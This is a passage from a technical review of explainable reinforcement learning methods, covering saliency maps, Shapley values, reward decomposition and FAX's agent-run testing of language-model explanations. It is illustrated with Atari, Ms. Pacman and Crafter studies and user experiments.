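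This is evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. The map may still have been accurate, because the agent may respond to tunnels in some places and not others. The test also measured only saliency, so it doesn't show whether the agent still aimed at the tunnels after they moved.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of where it was on its usual route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's reward by a different amount, but the score's saliency pattern stayed close to the original.

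The maps therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, which is useful to know because the score shouldn't affect how anyone plays. But they didn't show which changes to the score would do the most harm. For maps that masked whole objects, the main text reports a significant correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for only one of the four alterations, while the appendix gives significant p-values for three. The correlations are weak in any case, since the largest for any kind of map, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

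The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues report no substantial correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of play. This is roughly true of the object maps, where only one of the five enemies was clearly more salient when closer. The paper lists a correlation of −0.298 for another, but the p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03 much better. In the maps based on blurring, however, all five enemies were significantly more salient when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations for these maps fell to between −0.13 and 0.13. Someone who had only watched the game could easily have concluded that distance caused the saliency, but both probably depended on something else in the situation.

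Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations but can't establish them. Their tests support this, although they cover only three claims and two games. In each case, the error lay in inferring an explanation of the agent from the map, so the tests don't show whether the maps themselves are accurate.

### Testing the maps themselves

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) presents the first benchmark of how faithful such maps are. It compares five methods on agents trained to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. Two of the methods are SARFA and the blurring method, which the paper calls Noise Sensitivity. The other three are Occlusion Sensitivity, which covers one square at a time; RISE, which covers many random areas at once;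 and LIME, which divides the image into regions and fits a simple model to the effect of removing them.

In the first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the agent has learned should then change a great deal. Most did, but those from Noise Sensitivity changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Scoring only the chosen action largely solved this problem, which supports Puri and colleagues' objection to counting every action. LIME's maps also changed too little by one of the three similarity measures, probably because the borders between its regions stayed the same.

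The second test started with a completely hidden image and uncovered it in steps of 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the total, beginning with those the map scored highest. If the map is right, the agent's output for its original action should rise quickly, which Huber and colleagues measured as the area under the curve. They hid the pixels with either black or random colours, and tracked both the Q-value, which largely reflects how good the situation is, and the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. The table gives the best method in the main comparison, with its score in brackets.

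| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion (3.08) | SARFA (1.70) | RISE (1.10) | RISE (−0.01) |
| Breakout | LIME (7.48) | LIME (0.71) | LIME (−0.48) | RISE (0.85) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion (5.65) | SARFA (1.22) | RISE (0.92) | Random map (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME (1.11) | SARFA (0.59) | RISE (−0.39) | Random map (0.89) |

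SARFA performed best on the advantage in three games when pixels were hidden with black, as expected from a method designed to isolate the chosen action. In the examples that Huber and colleagues examined, the other methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, but SARFA never did. A high score indicates a good situation, but it is rarely a reason to choose one action over another.

When the test used random colours instead of black, a map of random scores beat every method on the advantage in two games. SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity returned to or near the top after a change in how they hid pixels while making their maps, but they then did only about as well as a random map in the black test. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether a method and the test hide pixels in the same way. Hiding pixels also gives the agent images unlike any it met in training, so a high score may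 partly reflect how the network reacts to black patches.

The benchmark's appendix also defines SARFA's K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D), which would raise the scores of features that SARFA is supposed to discount. If the code used the same formula, the benchmark tested a different method.

### Dividing the credit between features

Shapley values offer a way to handle features that matter only in combination, such as the two keys lying side by side. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings between its members. The calculation adds the members one at a time, records how much each one adds to the total, and averages over every possible order. For feature i out of n, this gives

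φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where C runs over every set of the other features and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that meets a set of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the full difference that the features make together, and a feature that never changes the result must get nothing.

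The answer depends on what v measures, and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three cases. For behaviour, v is the probability of an action. For outcomes, v is the return the agent would earn if it had to act on partial information in this state but behaved normally everywhere else. For predictions, v is the return estimated by someone who knows only some of the features, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

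In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table gives the Shapley value of the direction, which equals that of the distance in every case.

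| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The car turns right at one junction and left at the other, so without the sign the probability of turning right is 0.5. Reading the sign at the first junction raises this probability to 1, and the two features share the increase of 0.5. The outcome values at the first junction are zero because both turns earn the same return. The prediction values are negative because the sign shows that the car is at the junction with the lower return, 8 instead of the average of 8.5. At the second junction, a car that guessed would earn 4 on average, so the sign adds 5 to the return.

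A user who asked why the car turned right at the first junction would get a different impression from each column. Earlier studies often applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates, which gives the prediction column. A reader could easily take these numbers as reasons for what the agent did.

In this example, the car follows the direction and ignores the distance, but the method gives them equal credit because either one is enough to identify the junction. It fills in a missing feature by averaging over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. Beechey and colleagues describe an alternative that ignores the links between features, so it can combine "right" with "2 miles". This would correctly give the distance no credit, but it requires asking what the car would do at a sign that doesn't exist. The researchers warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes or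 the agent's internal reasoning. They also admit that in 2023 they accidentally swapped the values of two features and still published an interpretation of them, which shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for incorrect values.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. This still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which would be large compared with the values of 0.25 in the road-sign example.

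The largest version of the game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states, so one exact explanation would involve about 2 × 10²² terms. Training the two networks took about 1.9 million updates in total, only slightly more than for a version with 24 features. Nobody can check the estimates against exact values at this size. A low training error shows only that the second network has learned to explain the first one's approximation of v. In the small game, a variant without the first network took half as long to train and was more accurate. Beechey and Şimşek haven't yet tested whether the explanations help people.

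### Contrasting the chosen action with the others

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) presents VisionMask, which trains a separate network to produce saliency maps for an already trained agent. The network learns to keep the parts of the image that lead the agent to its usual choice and hide the rest. Training contrasts the map for the chosen action with the maps for the other actions, pushing them apart. It also contrasts each map with its inverse, because an agent that sees only irrelevant parts of the image should not clearly prefer any action.

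In six environments, VisionMask's maps were more faithful than those from five other methods. This result follows partly from the training, which rewards maps that make the agent repeat its choice, a goal closely related to the faithfulness criterion. A trained mask might also select a pattern that triggers the action even if those pixels had little effect in the full image.

The alternatives that VisionMask contrasts come from the agent's own list of actions and serve mainly to train the maps, whereas a user who asks "why this and not that?" supplies the foil. The user could still compare the map for the step towards the key with the map for the step towards the gap. If both were accurate, the first should include the mud, since without it the agent would go round, and the second should leave it out. But the first should also include the key and the lock, so the user would see three things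 that favour the agent's choice without learning that the mud is the one that makes plan B worse. A map for a single action also can't represent a plan of nine moves, so VisionMask can give the user part of an answer only if the foil is a single action.

### From one action to a pattern

Some behaviour needs explaining only because the agent repeats it. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that plays the same song, "The Final Countdown", for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable, so attributions for single actions would not reveal the problem.

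Averaging many attributions doesn't solve the problem. Beechey and colleagues proved that every feature's Shapley value for behaviour averages to zero over all the states the agent visits. The values measure differences from the agent's average behaviour, so they cancel out.

Rachum and colleagues propose defining the pattern first, as a function m that gives every policy a number. For the agent at the locked door, someone could collect a fixed set of mazes in which the key is no longer in its usual corner and define

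m(π) = average of [ π(step towards the corner) − π(step towards the key) ]

An agent that learned to visit the corner would score close to 1, and one that learned to fetch the key would score close to −1. In their sense, m is a contrastive behaviour because it turns "why does the agent prefer the corner to the key?" into "why is m high?" Calculating m requires only the action probabilities in the chosen states, so researchers don't have to simulate whole runs. If m is differentiable, they can calculate how each parameter of the network affects it, and then which training examples increased it.

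The paper outlines how three existing methods could explain such a number. One traces the number to training data, one uses Shapley values, and one searches for the smallest policy change that would alter it. Rachum and colleagues haven't implemented any of these explanations, though they provide a driving simulator for developing them. The user also has to do the hardest step, which is noticing the pattern before defining it. For example, the function for the corner is easy to write only if the user already suspects that the agent isn't looking for the key.

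### Finding a cue the agent shouldn't use

Attribution is most useful for raising the suspicion that an agent relies on the wrong inputs. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player in three Atari games, with a row of extra pixels at the top of the screen. The pixels showed some agents the expert's most likely action and were random for the others. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because only the agents that were shown the expert's likely action relied on the pixels.

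Comparing such an agent with a user's plan would not reveal this. As long as the hints are correct, both kinds of agent make similar moves, so a contrast would explain why a move is good without showing where the agent got it. A user also would not think to ask about the pixels before knowing that they mattered.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who chose the agent with the sounder strategy rose from 11 to 18, and 21 identified the extra pixels as the other agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell. The extra pixels were also easy to spot because they were away from the bricks and the ball.

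The key and its corner are harder to separate because they occupy the same place. If the key never moved in training, its position is the same in every state the agent has visited. Shapley values that rely on those states would therefore give the position no credit, whether the agent had learned to fetch the key or only to visit the corner. Hiding the key can distinguish the two agents, but it requires showing them an image they have never seen. The corner-visiting agent might then hesitate because the image is unfamiliar, and a saliency map would wrongly suggest that it relies on the key.

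## Whether people can identify an agent's goal from an explanation

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect an agent's choice, but a developer looking for faults also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play the same game for different rewards, so they knew each agent's true goal. One hundred people then saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose its goal from a list of four. Only the video explanation helped with every goal, and people's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right.

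### Four agents in one game

The game was Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating one of four energy pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, during which the player can eat them too. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a thesis with a fuller account of the study, gives the typical interval between each agent's rewards. The last column of the table follows from those intervals.

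| Goal | Reward | Total over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot, every 2 or 3 steps | 13 to 20 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each, every 20 to 30 steps | 1 or 2 |
| Survive | +0.5 for every step survived | 20 |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive | as low as −20 |

The last goal is deliberately irrational, because developers need to recognise agents that have learned the wrong thing.

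The video explanation showed what the agent had previously done from a similar screen. The second explanation forecast rewards, based on Towers and colleagues' 2024 method for splitting a Q-value by time. A chart showed the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the pattern in a sentence, for example that rewards would peak every 6 or 7 steps. The third explanation stated the agent's next action in a sentence. The fourth was a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights what favours the chosen action over the others.

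The researchers generated explanations of all four agents for each of 20 screens. Someone who ignored the explanation and judged by the screen alone would therefore be right 25% of the time on average, even if they had a favourite answer. So 25% is a fair baseline, although the study had no group without explanations. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

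### Which goals people recognised

The table gives the number of correct answers out of roughly 100 for each goal.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behaviour | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

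With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right. About five would do so by guessing, and between five and nine did so with the other explanations.

The video's main weakness was that people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one after pills and ghosts 46 times, more often than they identified it correctly. They also mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for the one after pills and ghosts 28 times. These last two agents both have a reason to move towards ghosts, so a short clip may not be enough to tell them apart.

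Only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from the sign of the forecast rewards without understanding their timing or size. For the other three agents, participants chose one of the three goals with positive rewards 275 times and were right 89 times (32%), about what they would have scored by picking one of the three at random. The forecast therefore seems to have helped people only to tell negative rewards from positive ones.

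The most common mistake with the forecast was identifying the surviving agent as the dot-eating one (42 times). As the first table shows, the two can have similar expected totals, but the surviving agent gets a small reward at every step, while the dot-eating agent gets a larger one every few steps. The predicted timing becomes less certain further ahead, which spreads each expected reward over several steps and could make the two charts look alike.

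People shown the next-action sentence identified the survival goal most accurately, partly because they chose that answer so often. They gave it 144 times out of 400, compared with 59 for pills and ghosts. On nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best action, so their explanations were identical and couldn't be used to tell those goals apart.

When people saw the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for every agent. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently misread the maps because the features they consider important for a goal differ from those that are important to a neural network. The published counts only weakly support this. A chi-squared test on them shows no significant relationship between the agent people saw and the goal they chose (p ≈ 0.2), so people may have been guessing.

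### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence after every answer, and rated each kind of explanation after its four questions.

| Explanation | Confident or very confident answers | Share of those that were right | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |
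| Forecast | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified the agent's goal correctly only about half as often with it. Its simplicity may have misled them, since "move left" is easy to understand even if the reason for moving left is not. Participants rated the forecast lowest for understanding, confidence and ease of use, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. Several said it was hard to interpret.

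For the video, more confident answers were more accurate, except for five very low-confidence answers that were mostly right. For the next-action sentence, the most confident answers were the least accurate, at 21%. Across all 16 questions, people's average confidence was only slightly correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.16), which could easily be chance in a sample of 100. The time they spent was more strongly correlated with accuracy (r = 0.33). The researchers call this correlation weak, but one that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). Some people may have rushed, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions about the task and each explanation.

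### What the comparison supports

The two explanations of the future helped participants identify the agent's goal better than the two that covered only the next action. But the test favoured them, because an agent's goal concerns what it will do over many steps. If participants had been asked to predict the next action, the sentence stating that action would have given them the answer. The forecast's advantage also came almost entirely from one goal.

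The video's advantage may come more from showing the agent's behavior than from explaining it. A group that only watched each agent play from the current screen would have helped separate these effects. The results still suggest that footage of an agent is a hard baseline for other explanations to beat.

None of the four explanations was contrastive or subgoal-based, so the results are only indirect evidence about those types. Participants saw the forecast only for the action the agent chose, but developers could make it contrastive by subtracting the expected rewards for one action from those for another. Towers does this for the submarine game Seaquest, comparing firing now with doing nothing. The difference shows an earlier reward for firing, a later one for doing nothing, and almost nothing after that, so waiting delays the reward but doesn't lose it.

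Subgoal-based explanations are awkward to test by asking people to identify the agent's goal, because "it is going to the energy pill so that it can eat the ghosts" nearly states the goal. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation containing the full goal would defeat the purpose of the test. In the closest existing test, by Luss and colleagues, people used strategic states to distinguish a Pac-Man agent that ate food from one that hunted a ghost. Choosing between only two goals is easier, so the accuracy figures aren't comparable.

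### Splitting expected reward by type

An earlier experiment included an explanation that does allow contrasts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value according to where the rewards come from. Developers first divide the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. The agent then learns a separate value Q_c for each type c, and the values add up to the ordinary Q-value:

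Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. A display can show each Q_c as a bar, and people can compare the bars for two actions to see the trade-off between them. In the locked-door world, the reward types could be a penalty of 1 for every move, an extra penalty of 2 for entering mud, and the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the agent is at the edge of the mud.

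| Reward type | Turn back for the key | Step into the mud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | −12 | −8 | −4 |
| Mud | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Goal | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

Turning back takes four more moves but avoids a mud penalty of 6. The bars show both differences and how much each one counts, which a list of consequences would not. However, like belief maps, they compare single actions, so the bars for the first step towards the gap would leave out the mud. A user asking about plan B would have to ask about the right step to get the relevant answer.

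The bars are faithful in that their totals determine the agent's choice. But they don't explain how the network arrived at them, and the agent's expectations may be wrong. The method also has to be part of training.

### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an agent has to attack one of four objects on each map. It gains points for harming enemies and loses them for harming allies or taking damage. The 124 participants had no background in AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars with six types of reward, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing what it did and their group's explanation, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier decisions.

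At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, which saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to improve significantly over the control group. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a benefit from bars alone.

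The bars also revealed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. After training, it attacked allies only when it had no other option, but it had learned its predictions while still making random moves, some of which hit allies. All eight people who noticed the error had seen the bars. Only about half of all participants saw bars, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the weak blackjack agent, watching the agent play would not have revealed the error.

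Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group did about as badly as guessing or worse. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither the most. Some people with both tried to take everything into account, while those with neither used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

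How researchers measure understanding therefore matters even when they don't rely on ratings. If Anderson and colleagues had collected only descriptions, showing people both explanations would have looked clearly best, but with only predictions it would have been hard to recommend.

### What ratings miss

Anderson and colleagues did not report satisfaction ratings, but a later study of reward bars did. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. They analysed answers from 127 people for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. In both, people who saw the bars were significantly more accurate than those who saw only videos of the agent. However, the bars did not raise confidence or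 satisfaction above the levels for HIGHLIGHTS videos, so a study that collected only ratings would have missed the bars' main benefit, which was accuracy.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they come close to displaying the agent's priorities. This may also explain why the bars worked better than videos in their study, while the video worked better than the forecast in the 2025 study. The bars had labels such as "eating power pills", but participants who saw the forecast had to work out which goal would produce those rewards.

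Other studies have found similar gaps. Boggess and colleagues tested summaries of how a team of agents coordinates its tasks on 20 people. Participants answered questions about the team more accurately with the summaries than with a set of flowcharts, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for the summaries. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of explanations about US Social Security, found that people reported satisfaction even with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but offer no useful information. Test scores better identified the explanations that helped.

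These results weaken the case for methods tested only by asking people's opinions, such as those of van der Waa and colleagues and Sakai and colleagues. Whether people like an explanation can matter if they would otherwise ignore it, but liking it doesn't show that it improved their understanding. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants rated the best of the four explanations highest but the second-best lowest.

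Ratings may be even less informative when an explanation is unfaithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted graphs into two classes. Each group saw graphs with highlighting that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that determined the AI's answer. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answers to 20 more graphs. With fully correct highlighting, they were right 69% of the time, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, they were right 52.5% of the time, barely above chance, but 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct, but in most cases hardly at all when it wasn't.

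## Checking an explanation's claims by running the agent

People can feel that they understand an AI even when its explanations are partly wrong, so a system that explains an agent can't rely on its users to notice mistakes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a system that looks for mistakes before the user sees the explanation. A language model drafts an explanation of a trained agent's action, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by changing the agent's situation and running the agent. *TalkToAgent* also used language models, to write foil policies and describe the results, but it didn't test the descriptions.

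### From a draft to tested claims

FAX starts with a question about an action the agent took in a particular state. The language model identifies the information required, calls some of its four tools and writes a draft. State Editing changes the state as requested and runs the agent on the result. A counterfactual search looks for small changes to the state that change the agent's action. SHAP estimates Shapley values for the state's features, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out the five most important moments of the current game.

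One example comes from the survival game Crafter. The draft explains that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. This sounds right to anyone who knows the game, since players need a stone pickaxe to collect iron. In *SPRING* (2023), a language model playing Crafter chose to make the pickaxe for exactly this reason. But the trained agent may have had a different one. FAX checks the draft in four steps:

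1. It splits the draft into claims that a test could contradict. The link between the pickaxe and iron is one such claim.
2. It looks at the evidence for each claim. A claim needs testing if it rests only on SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS or the language model's own knowledge, or if it conflicts with the state.
3. It plans up to three tests per claim and notes in advance which result would count against it. For the pickaxe, it could remove the iron from the state. If the claim is right, the agent should then do something else.
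4. It runs the agent on the edited state. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted. If the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, it marks the claim as corroborated. An invalid or ambiguous test leaves the claim inconclusive.

The final answer keeps the corroborated claims and removes or rewrites the refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or presents them as uncertain.

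Kim and colleagues use the pickaxe claim as an illustration and don't report the result of the test. Removing the iron is a fair test in one respect, because the agent can still make a stone pickaxe without it. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter, lists the requirements as wood, stone and a nearby table. Removing the stone would reveal little, because the agent then couldn't make the pickaxe, whatever its reason for wanting one.

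However, the test could refute a true claim. The agent observes only a small part of the map and may make the pickaxe to mine iron it finds later, so it would make one even with no iron in view. It may also make the pickaxe because the first stone pickaxe earns its own reward in the standard game. The agent's input records which achievements it has unlocked, so FAX could mark this one as unlocked and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. The test's results therefore depend heavily on which edits the language model proposes.

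### Direct and indirect evidence

Kim and colleagues call a tool "inherently faithful" if running the agent determines whether the tool's main statement is true. For example, the statement "the agent chooses action a in the edited state s′" is true exactly when π(s′) = a. The counterfactual search can use any shortcut to find candidates, because it accepts one only after running the agent and confirming that the action changes.

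SHAP also runs the agent on altered inputs, but it combines many outputs into one score per feature, using background data to fill in missing features. Even if the agent ignored a feature, as the car ignored the distance on the road signs, no single run could show that a score of 0.3 for that feature was wrong. HIGHLIGHTS shows moments that actually happened, but the claim that they explain the current action is still an inference. FAX uses both tools to suggest claims but not to confirm them.

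Editing the state to move the key could distinguish the agent that fetches it from the one that only visits the key's original corner, but the unfamiliar state might itself make either agent behave oddly. This is less of a problem in Crafter because it generates a new world for every game, though a language model can still specify impossible combinations.

Each test gives direct evidence, but only about one edited state. A successful counterfactual shows that a change is enough to alter the action, though other changes might alter it too. Like a saliency map, a test can also miss a cause that has a backup, such as one of two keys lying side by side, and FAX could then reject a true claim.

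### Three agents in one game

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, sleeps and fights monsters. It has 17 actions and 22 achievements, some of which depend on long chains of earlier ones. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. Hafner recorded 100 games played by five human experts, who unlocked every achievement in only five of those games.

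Kim and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for diamond-related achievements and Item Hoarder for carrying more items, while Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Two agents can take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so a good explanation has to reflect the particular agent as well as the game.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each consisting of an agent, a state and a question.

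| Kind of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword? |
| What-if | 11 | Does the model change its action if its inventory is empty? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will the model sleep? |
| Plan | 10 | What is the model's future plan? |

Seven of the ten why-questions include a foil, either making a sword or running away from monsters. The other three are about why the agent collects wood. The published results don't separate the two groups, so they don't show whether FAX is better at contrastive questions. None of the questions includes a detailed course of action like plan B.

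### Scores for each kind of question

A language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the state that would test the claim, and the action the agent should then take. The benchmark runs the agent on each edited state and scores the explanation by the share of predictions that match the agent's actions. Picking one of the 17 actions at random would be right about 6% of the time.

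The predicted action has to match the agent's action exactly. Suppose the explanation is that Pacifist walks away from zombies, and the language model places a zombie on the agent's left and predicts a move to the right. If the agent moves up instead, the prediction counts as wrong, even though the agent walked away.

The idea comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which tested language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that the model's answers meet, and generality is the variety of questions whose answers the explanation helps to predict. The Crafter score measures precision. In the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of only about 80% on yes-or-no questions,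 and precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

The table compares FAX with four alternatives. The dashboard shows the output of every tool except State Editing, without a language model to interpret it. The untested draft comes from the same steps as FAX up to the start of testing. In the reflection condition, the language model reconsiders and rewrites its draft without running any tests.

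| | Dashboard | Language model without tools | Untested draft | Reflection | FAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| What-if | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Plan | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Average faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
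| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

FAX scored highest on every kind of question and averaged 0.46, more than twice the best alternative's 0.20. A fifth system, which could use the tools freely but had no required testing step, averaged 0.18. Testing helped least with what-if questions, perhaps because a system can often answer these with a single state edit while it is still gathering information.

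The explanations written by language models were almost equally fluent and relevant whether or not FAX had tested them, so a user would be unlikely to spot the unfaithful ones from the writing alone. The dashboard led to more accurate predictions than the untested drafts, though it was far harder to read.

Reflection did no better than leaving the draft alone, so rewriting by itself doesn't account for FAX's advantage. The 0.18 for reflection came from a separate scoring run, in which FAX scored 0.40 and the unrevised drafts 0.18, so the fairer estimate of the benefit of testing over reflection is 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 41 scenarios share only 14 game states. But FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

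To achieve this improvement, FAX used about 38,700 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per question, compared with 14,900 for an untested draft. More than half of the predictions made from its explanations were still wrong.

### Tests that come from the explanation

The language model derives the tests from each explanation's own claims, so different explanations get different tests. This can favour narrow explanations. At the locked door, one explanation might be that the agent goes round by the gap if the key is missing and straight through the door if it is unlocked. Another might be that the agent takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The second covers many more situations, but predicting an action from it requires adding up the penalties for each new map, which leaves more room for error. The first could easily score higher, even though it would not help predict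 the agent's route if someone moved the mud.

FAX may especially benefit from this because it runs the same kind of test that the benchmark uses for scoring. If its final answer mentions what the agent did after an edit, the evaluator can repeat that edit and predict the result it has just read. Kim and colleagues gave such copied tests less weight in a separate experiment on tabular data, but not in Crafter. They also had each explanation rated for how useful it would be in new situations, and FAX and the untested drafts both scored 0.90. However, a language model gave those ratings, and most systems scored close to the maximum.

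FAX also had more opportunities to run the agent than the systems it beat. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare it with a system that had the same number of runs but no specific claims to test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more information about the agent.

A different score avoids tests that depend on the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, chose test questions from existing datasets that differed from the original question in at most two features. Five language models predicted another model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

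(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, scores 0.33. Scores for the 18 models tested ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A similar test in Crafter would use a fixed set of edited states for every explanation and include predictions made without an explanation.

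### A language model in place of a reader

In the Crafter benchmark, the evaluator, a language model, writes the tests and the predictions, and running the agent shows whether the predictions are right. This is better than asking a model whether an explanation seems faithful. Still, an explanation can lose points because the evaluator misread it or asked for an invalid edit. With a smaller evaluator from the same family, FAX's score fell to 0.28, still above the dashboard's 0.17.

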